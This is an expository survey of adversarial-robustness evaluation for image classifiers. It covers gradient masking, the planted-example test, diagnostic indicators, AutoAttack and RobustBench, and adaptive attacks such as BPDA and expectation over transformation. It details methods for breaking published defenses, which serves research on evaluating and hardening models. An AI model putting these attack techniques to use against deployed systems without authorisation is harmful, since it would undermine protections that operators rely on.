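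The standard AutoAttack suite left this defense with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Zhang and colleagues held the random choices fixed, which made the loss change much more smoothly from one image to the next. The loss still had a local minimum that could trap an attack, so randomness was not the only obstacle. When they also replaced CrossMax with a plain average, PGD worked reliably.

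CrossMax could have produced that result by making the model robust or by hiding adversarial examples from PGD. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues tested the full defense on the images that fooled the averaged version. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% when PGD attacked the full defense directly, so CrossMax was masking gradients. Averaging over the randomness lowered accuracy to 27.5%. More steps, more random draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the variation of about two points between runs.

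In an earlier version of the study, the attack had the opposite problem and succeeded too often. It ran in stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after ten stages a pixel could have moved by ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the mistake. A positive control would not have revealed it, because an attack that exceeds its budget also succeeds on vulnerable models. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images and used a separate program to check them against the original defense and data.

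### Defenses that others have already broken

Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that never works on any model. They ask anyone who introduces a new attack to test it on defenses that other researchers have already broken. This is a harder control than an undefended model, because the attack has to overcome a defense. The control works best if the broken defense resembles the new one, since an attack that beats a defense based on rounding may still fail against one based on randomness.

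Attacks from public software libraries need checking too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks under a shared limit on computation. Nobody knows the true robust accuracy of these networks, so AttackBench combines the best results from all the attacks at each perturbation budget and scores each attack by how close it comes to that combined result. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. However, an attack loses no points for missing adversarial examples that all the other attacks also miss.

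### Planting an adversarial example

The strongest control leaves most of the defense in place and adds a weakness on purpose. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a test that does this separately for each image:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. The output of these layers, f*(x), is the image's features.
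2. Draw 999 random images around the original, using at most about 95% of the budget. Then draw one more image in which every pixel has moved up or down by the full budget. This is the planted image.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the original and its 999 neighbors fall in class 0 and the planted image falls in class 1. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip this image.
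4. Move the boundary between the classes until it almost touches the planted image's features. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new classifier, with the same settings.

The new classifier chooses a class by the sign of h, where w and b are the weights and bias of the new layer:

$$h(x) = w\cdot f^*(x) + b,\qquad h(x_{\text{original}}) < 0 < h(x_{\text{planted}})$$

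The planted image lies within the budget and gets a different label from the original, so the true robust accuracy is 0%. Any image in class 1 within the budget counts as a success for the attack, not just the planted one. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 CIFAR-10 images per defense and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

The rescaling matters for defenses like the classifier with multiplied logits. If the new layer had logits of ordinary size, the gradient would no longer round to zero. PGD could then pass the test and still fail to change the input on the real model.

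A weak attack can pass a test that is too easy, so the evaluator also runs a random search with about as many samples as the attack uses. Adding more neighbors in class 0, or moving the class boundary closer to the planted image, makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate, or if random search does about as well.

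They tried this on a defense for which three attacks had left 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% accuracy. As the class boundary moved closer to the planted image, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. So on this defense, the test distinguished strong attacks from weak ones.

Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack must fool both the classifier and the detector. To test an attack on such a defense, the evaluator redraws the planted image until the detector accepts it. But the detector may reject few images in the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also require the attack to pass an inverted version of the test, in which the detector rejects the planted image and the attack has to find a rejected image.

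### Results on thirteen published defenses

Eleven of the 13 original evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

Sarkar and colleagues' attack on their own defense succeeded on only 4% of the modified classifiers. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, which altered the model's behavior. Freezing these statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and lowered the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. A second defense used a detector, which the original attack did not target. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

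All 13 original evaluations overstated robustness, so the result measures how well the test catches bad evaluations, not how common they are. The test missed two of them. In one, the attack was designed to change the model's predicted label instead of moving it away from the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not expose this because its two-class models make no mistakes on unaltered images. For the other defense, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

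An attack with no such mistake can also pass the test and still miss a weakness of the original model. The test replaces the last layer and reduces ten classes to two, so it may remove the obstacle that makes the attack fail on the real defense. The original model's adversarial examples may also be harder to find than the planted one. Zimmermann and colleagues call passing the test a necessary condition for a sound evaluation, and they advise designers of unusual defenses to develop their own version of it.

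An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks scored below 95% but still broke their defenses. A positive control matters for interpreting an attack's failures, and these attacks had succeeded on most images. But their low scores suggest that a better attack could reduce the defenses' accuracy further.

### Looking for the cause of a failure

A failed control does not explain what went wrong. Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators that an evaluator can calculate while running a gradient attack, each with a suggested remedy:

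| Problem | When the indicator fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use an approximate derivative for the faulty component |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over the model's randomness or over small changes to the image |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that was not adversarial | Return the best image found |
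| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Poor substitute | The image fools the substitute model but not the defense | Attack a model or loss that includes every part of the defense |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable loss on a few images before running the full attack, since either would make the run pointless. The next three checks come after the run. If none of them reveals a problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator reruns it with an unlimited budget.

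Pintor and colleagues discovered that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries could discard successful attacks, because they returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defense, this affected 23% of the images.

The researchers then tested seven defenses on 100 images each. The table gives the problems they detected in the original attack, and robust accuracy before and after they repaired it:

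| Defense | Problems detected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradient, dead end | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable loss, discarded success, unfinished search, dead end | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable loss, discarded success, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | unfinished search, dead end | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | unfinished search, dead end | 77% | 1% |
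| JPEG compression | poor substitute | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | unfinished search, dead end | 75% | 3% |

PGD triggered none of the indicators on the undefended network or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. This is some evidence against false alarms, but Pintor and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same models. For unstable loss, the choice of threshold hardly mattered, since the average change was at least 40% on the two noisy defenses and at most about 3% on the others. It could matter for a new defense whose average change falls in between.

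The dead-end indicator also fired on all six other published robust models in the study. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of these models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attacks can get stuck, but not how many adversarial images they missed at the budget of 8. Pintor and colleagues also acknowledge that a model is not necessarily robust when none of the six indicators fires, since the indicators detect only known problems.

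### Recent use

Zhang and colleagues ran the planted-example test on the original evaluation of the defense with CrossMax, and the attack succeeded on only 60% of the images. This gave them reason to distrust the reported robustness before they had built a better attack. The study is not independent support for the test, though, because two of the test's designers, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the study.

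Some designers still use the older warning signs to argue that their defenses do not mask gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites attacks that improve with more iterations and larger budgets, and a black-box attack that does worse than white-box ones. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its defense "passes all checks" on the list of five signs. Its evidence for the random-sampling check is that gradient attacks still fool the model on some images, which misreads the check as Rakin and colleagues did in 2018.

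## Standard attack suites: AutoAttack and RobustBench

In most of the failed evaluations so far, the defense's designers also chose the attack and its settings. A standard attack suite instead runs the same attacks with the same settings on every defense, so the results are comparable and anyone can repeat the test.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released the best-known suite, AutoAttack, with their 2020 paper *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They proposed it as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack. A robustness claim is false if AutoAttack breaks the defense, but evaluators still have to try attacks designed for any defense that survives. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of the field's main benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

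With a shared suite, evaluators also don't have to choose among unreliable attack implementations. *AttackBench* (2024), the comparison described earlier, found that very few attacks outperformed the rest, and that implementation faults kept many from finding better adversarial images or from running at all.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

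| Attack | What it looks for | What it uses | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | any wrong label | gradients | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | nine wrong labels, one at a time | gradients | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | gradients | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square | any wrong label, by random search | the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

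The nine target labels are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting one label at a time usually works better than an untargeted attack, probably because the untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong label currently scores highest, even if another would be easier to reach. On models for datasets other than MNIST, targeting strengthened the DLR attack in 35 of 36 cases. In one of those 35, it lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

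### How APGD shortens its steps

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best value differs from model to model. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so a single step can carry a pixel from one edge to the other. At fixed checkpoints it then decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

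- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

There are 19 steps between iterations 22 and 41, for example. If 15 of them raised the loss, APGD normally keeps the step size, but if only 14 did, APGD halves it. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. Long steps let the attack explore the allowed range early, and short ones refine the result later. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path. The user sets only the number of iterations, and the checkpoints scale with that number.

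Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of iterations. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most successful version of PGD. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size.

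APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where PGD worked best with a constant step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses mask their gradients. Steps that long amount to a partly guided random search, which can succeed where following the gradient carefully fails.

### A loss that rescaling cannot change

Multiplying a model's logits by a large constant can stop PGD without changing any of the model's decisions, as the earlier worked example showed. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes this problem by dividing one logit difference by another:

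$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_1st and z_3rd are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly, and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit.

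If the correct class has a logit of 12 and two other classes have 0 and −4, the loss is −12/16, or −0.75. If a defender multiplies every logit by 10, the loss becomes −120/160, which is still −0.75. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the differences between logits stay the same. The loss and its gradient are therefore identical for every image before and after the rescaling, so APGD takes the same steps on both models.

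The targeted version needs a small change. It replaces the closest rival in the top of the fraction with the target class t. If t happened to be in third place, the top and bottom would differ only in sign, and the loss would stay at −1 however the attack changed the image. Croce and Hein avoid this by using the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\text{3rd}} + z_{\text{4th}})}$$

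Neither version works with only two classes, as in the planted-example test, because there is no third logit. A scale-free loss also still depends on gradients, so it does not help against a defense whose gradients point the wrong way.

### How the four attacks cover for each other

The suite includes FAB and Square for such cases. FAB often works on models with masked gradients even though it uses gradients. Square doesn't use gradients; it changes square patches of the image at random and keeps each change that moves the model's scores in the attacker's favor.

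These four CIFAR-10 models show how differently the attacks can perform. Each figure is the accuracy left after the attack:

| Defense | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
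| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks perform almost equally well and Square is clearly weaker. On the k-winners-take-all defense, Square does better than any gradient attack, and FAB fails on every image. This defense keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so the model's output jumps as the image changes, and gradients reveal little about where the jumps are.

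Square was also the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in the study. Across all 49 deterministic models, APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on a model, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

### The re-evaluation of published defenses

Those 49 models came mostly from papers at recent leading conferences. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used an attack that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

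Much of the overestimation seems to come from the loss that designers had used in their attacks. APGD with cross-entropy, the usual choice, found lower robust accuracy than published for only 21 models, while APGD with the DLR loss did for 45. Several defenses that had claimed record robustness were less robust than the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses, for which they modified the attacks. APGD averaged 20 gradients at each step, and Square accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left FAB out of three tests because its images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise can move them back to the correct class. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

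These results do not show how common weak evaluations were across the field. Several research groups did not answer requests for their models or could not supply them, and their defenses may have been better or worse than the ones in the study.

### RobustBench and its admission rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, collected robustness claims and relied on outside researchers to attack them, but too few did. RobustBench scores every entry with AutoAttack first and adds results from other attacks as they come in.

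RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. To submit a defense, its designers must have a public paper and give the maintainers the trained model, which doesn't have to be made public. The maintainers can temporarily list an entry without the model, marked as unverified.

The attacker has white-box access. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels (ℓ∞) or the whole image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit is 4 levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 20 on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 leaderboard, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. RobustBench also has leaderboards for common image corruptions, but these measure average accuracy on degraded images, without an attacker.

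RobustBench excludes three kinds of model, which correspond closely to the causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described.

**Models with zero gradients.** If a model rounds its input pixels, its gradients are zero almost everywhere, so an evaluator needs either a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or an approximate gradient designed for that defense. Croce and colleagues saw no way to standardize the approximation, and they knew of no defense that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

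Averaging gradients often works for attacking randomized models. These models may also label the same image differently on different runs, so robust accuracy doesn't mean quite the same thing for them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help researchers prove it.

**Some models run an optimization loop for each input.** Calculating a gradient through the loop is difficult or takes a lot of compute, and attackers usually have to combine several losses by hand.

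AutoAttack warns the user when a model breaks one of these rules. The rules also bias the leaderboard, as its designers admit, because they exclude even good defenses of certain kinds. The designers valued reliable scores over openness, and promised to lift a restriction once someone develops a reliable standard test for that kind of model.

The leaderboard excludes models that optimize at inference. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked a representative selection of these defenses case by case. None was significantly more robust than a conventional defense, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect while making it slower to run. The researchers still consider the approach promising, and added steps for testing it to the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

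The exclusions apply only to the leaderboard, so anyone can still run AutoAttack on an excluded kind of model and publish the result. The CrossMax defense, which adds random noise, looked far more robust under AutoAttack than under the attack Zhang and colleagues designed for it.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Each entry shows both its AutoAttack score and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other attack on record. The ranking uses the best known figure. On 2 April 2026, these were the leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench for an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels:

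| Rank | Entry | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling-law study, larger network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse added to the network above (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Scaling-law study, smaller network (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Robust Principles (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Better Diffusion Models (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

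The top network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The best result on the CIFAR-100 board a day later was 42.66%. The best CIFAR-10 result was 65.87% in late 2020 and rose by about eight points over the next five and a half years. Neither board has an entry from a paper later than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting their models.

Readers of the RobustBench leaderboard can easily use the wrong column. For example, Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, because he uses the AutoAttack scores, but a stronger attack had already moved it to second place.

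The two columns also give a rough idea of how often AutoAttack overstates robustness. They differ for 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. For 12 of these, the difference is at most 0.37 points, and most of these small differences come from adding one more targeted attack to the suite. The other four models differ by between 2 and 11 points, and all four have an unusual component. This supports using AutoAttack for conventional networks with adversarial training. But for the remaining 82 models, the columns may agree because nobody has tried a better attack.

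### Entries that AutoAttack misjudged

MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and replaces features close to their average value with that average. Small changes to those features then have no effect, which can hide useful gradients from an attack. The stronger attack runs APGD with an approximate derivative for this component. Another entry, Stable Neural ODE, adds a block that calculates its output by solving a differential equation. The extra attack on it was a simple transfer attack, which used adversarial images built on the underlying network.

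| Entry | AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Underlying network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-10 network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on Robust Principles | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-100 network | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In every row, the network appears more robust with the added component under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack brings the result below that of the network alone. All of these figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the components do harm, but they also provide no evidence of an improvement.

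RobustBench has an automatic check that should catch such cases. It marks a score as potentially unreliable if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones. The check was prompted by the k-winners-take-all model, where Square lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 restarts instead of one, that model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

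RobustBench marks the k-winners-take-all and Stable Neural ODE scores as potentially unreliable, but none of the MeanSparse scores. A likely reason is that Square is much weaker than a gradient attack on most CIFAR-10 models. If masking causes gradient attacks to fail on only two or three percent of the images, Square may well fail on the same images. The check can therefore detect severe masking but miss a smaller amount that is still enough to change which model ranks first.

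### Tuning, shortcuts and narrow threat models

Designers can also tune a defense to a fixed public test without meaning to. If a designer tries ten versions and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, that selects for real robustness, but also for weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. To counter this, RobustBench invites anyone with a better attack to submit the results. This depends on volunteers willing to study one defense at a time, unless language models learn to do that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tries to measure whether they can.

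Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. Before RobustBench, researchers tested most new ℓ∞ attacks on the same two families of adversarially trained models. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack beat the runner-up by only 0.03 points. RobustBench offered more than 80 models for download, partly so that researchers could test new attacks on a wider range of models.

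Some researchers shorten the suite to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40. This gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. The paper's own comparisons are fair because it tests the baseline models the same way. But the top two CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard are only 0.61 points apart, so scores from the shortened suite aren't comparable with the official ranking.

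*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) avoids AutoAttack in its main results for a different reason. The suite reduced nearly all ordinary models to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare, so the study used the one-step method and PGD instead. A weaker attack can produce a wider range of accuracies, but the differences may reflect how well the attack works on each model as much as how robust the models are.

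Another criticism is that the budgets exclude many changes an attacker could make. Croce and colleagues chose small changes because these should not alter the correct label, and they describe resistance to them as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They warn that a high score does not make a model safe to deploy. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 entries under several distance measures and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points. A model's rank under the ℓ∞ budget may therefore be a poor guide to its robustness against attackers who can make other kinds of changes.

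The boards also list each model's accuracy without an attack, but not the accuracy of a similar undefended network. Bunzel estimates that, without an attack, the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget are on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks, although for more than half of them he had to use a related architecture for the comparison.

Croce and colleagues hoped that others would extend the approach to language tasks and malware detection, and TamperBench now provides a suite of fine-tuning attacks for language models. RobustBench still covers only image classifiers, and most of its entries are for 32-by-32-pixel images.

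## Designing an attack for a particular defense

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defense, so it can miss a weakness that only an adaptive attack, one tailored to the defense, would find. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But for each of the thirteen recent defenses they picked from leading conferences, they found a better attack than its designers had used.

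None of these attacks needed a new technique. Defense designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Most papers on attacks gave them little help with this because they described only the version that finally worked, not the guesses and failures that led to it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote up the whole process for each defense.

### The working method

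The attacker first reads the paper and looks for results that seem wrong. One of the thirteen papers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change any 55 pixels. This was implausible, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack through the whole defense, and it succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

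The code often explains an odd result. In the paper *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a loss built from logit differences, an unusually large gap. The code showed that this version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so its steps shrank to almost nothing whenever the classifier was confident.

The attacker then forms a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail and looks for the component that the defense depends on. For example, one classifier combined three networks, random sampling and a detector, and added up four scores for each class. Only one score differed much between classes. Running PGD on that score alone, with more random samples, reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

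Next, the attacker chooses a loss, which should be easy to optimize and consistent. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If it isn't consistent, the attack can fail even when it maximizes the loss.

The attacker tries the simplest attack first and adds to it only if it fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug. Against a defense in which three networks vote, Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. This loss isn't consistent, since fooling two networks is enough, but the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't need a better loss.

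Sometimes revising an attack only means changing its settings. Another group of networks had a claimed accuracy of 48.4% under a 10-step attack. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and three repeats reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves toward the original, eventually reduced it to 0%.

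### Error-correcting codes: unstable arithmetic

This defense gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones. A separate network predicts each digit, and the classifier picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions, so an attacker should have to fool several networks at once. The designers claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image gray. They saw the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy at a budget of 0.5 should have fallen much further.

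The cause was in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then took a logarithm, applied another exponential function to get probabilities, and took a second logarithm to calculate the loss. Some of these operations would cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they cause the same kind of rounding error as the multiplied logits did earlier, and the gradient disappears.

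Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a loss built from logit differences, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels with five random starts and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

### k-winners-take-all: a gradient that is only valid nearby

K-winners-take-all is designed to make its gradients useless by keeping only the largest values in each layer. Its claimed accuracy was 50.0% with adversarial training and 13.1% without.

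Their main evidence of robustness to black-box attacks came from testing adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the model, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even good transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% or lower accuracy under attack.

When the researchers ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, the loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from an image. The plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even when the image changed by less than 0.1%. The gradient was correct within each flat stretch but gave no information about the next one.

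This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. The attack follows an average loss,

$$\bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

where δ is random noise that the attacker adds to the image. Averaging smooths out the jumps. With σ equal to the budget of 8 brightness levels, the attack used 20,000 noisy copies to estimate each gradient. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, so the added component made the network less robust.

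### Asymmetrical adversarial training: a loss that rewards failure

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defense to survive. An ordinary classifier predicts a class, and a separate detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The designers trained the detectors on adversarial images and wrote an adaptive attack against the whole system. They claimed 30% robust accuracy with thresholds that rejected 5% of ordinary images.

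The fault was in the attack's loss. Once the classifier gave a wrong label, the attack tried to maximize

$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

where hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i and y is the true class. But only the detector for the predicted class matters. Suppose the true class is cat, the classifier predicts dog, and detectors accept scores above 0. An image with a dog score of −1 and a truck score of 3 has a loss of 3, but the defense rejects it. An image with a dog score of 1 and a truck score of −2 fools the defense and has a loss of only 1. PGD would prefer the failed image.

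Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class t at a time. Their attack first raises the classifier's logit for t above the others, then raises hₜ. Repeating this for all nine wrong classes, with 100 steps each, reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A similar attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% on a second version of the defense, in which the detectors also choose the label. The networks already had useful gradients, so approximating or averaging them would not have fixed the original attack.

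### A stand-in on the backward pass

Three general techniques work in many cases where gradients are the problem. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is for shattered gradients, which come from components such as rounding or image compression. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in 2018.

A program calculates a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model, and the backward pass works back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's derivative. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, it replaces the faulty component's derivative with that of a smooth stand-in. If d is the faulty component, f the classifier after it, and g the stand-in, then

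$$\nabla_x L\big(f(d(x)),y\big)\;\approx\; J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L\big(f(v),y\big)\Big|_{v=d(x)}$$

where J_g is the matrix of g's derivatives. If d changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can be the identity function, g(x) = x. The formula then gives the classifier's ordinary gradient at the processed image.

Suppose a defense rounds pixels to the nearest tenth, so a pixel of 0.66 becomes 0.7. The true gradient is zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixel. With BPDA, if the classifier's loss rises when this pixel gets darker, PGD lowers the original pixel a little at each step. The classifier still receives 0.7 until the pixel drops below 0.65, and then it receives 0.6.

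The stand-in should usually replace the component only on the backward pass, because an attack that also uses it on the forward pass is optimizing against a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack on PixelDefend stopped working, and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times weaker.

A poor stand-in also weakens the attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared several stand-ins on a network defended with thermometer encoding. The defended network kept 18.5% accuracy when the attack used the identity function, and 3.7% when it used a small network trained to imitate the encoding. For JPEG compression, the identity function worked best because the trained stand-ins overfitted their limited data.

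BPDA fails when no smooth function behaves like the component. The detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* accepts an image only if random noise barely changes the prediction and an attack needs few steps to change that prediction. The detector's designers used BPDA on two of the four terms in their attack's loss, and the attack failed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA works only on functions that are already almost differentiable.

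They avoided using that gradient. They made an adversarial image that the classifier labeled with high confidence, then searched along the line between that image and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

The technique can also help when a component's derivative is correct but useless. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models.

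### Averaging over the defense's randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which exposed the noise-injection defense earlier, is for stochastic gradients. If r stands for the defense's random choices, the attack estimates the gradient of the average loss from n fresh draws at every step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

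The random error in this average is proportional to 1/√n, so using 100 draws instead of one cuts the error to a tenth but takes 100 times the computation. Ten draws were enough against stochastic activation pruning. In the attack on the CrossMax defense, Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws.

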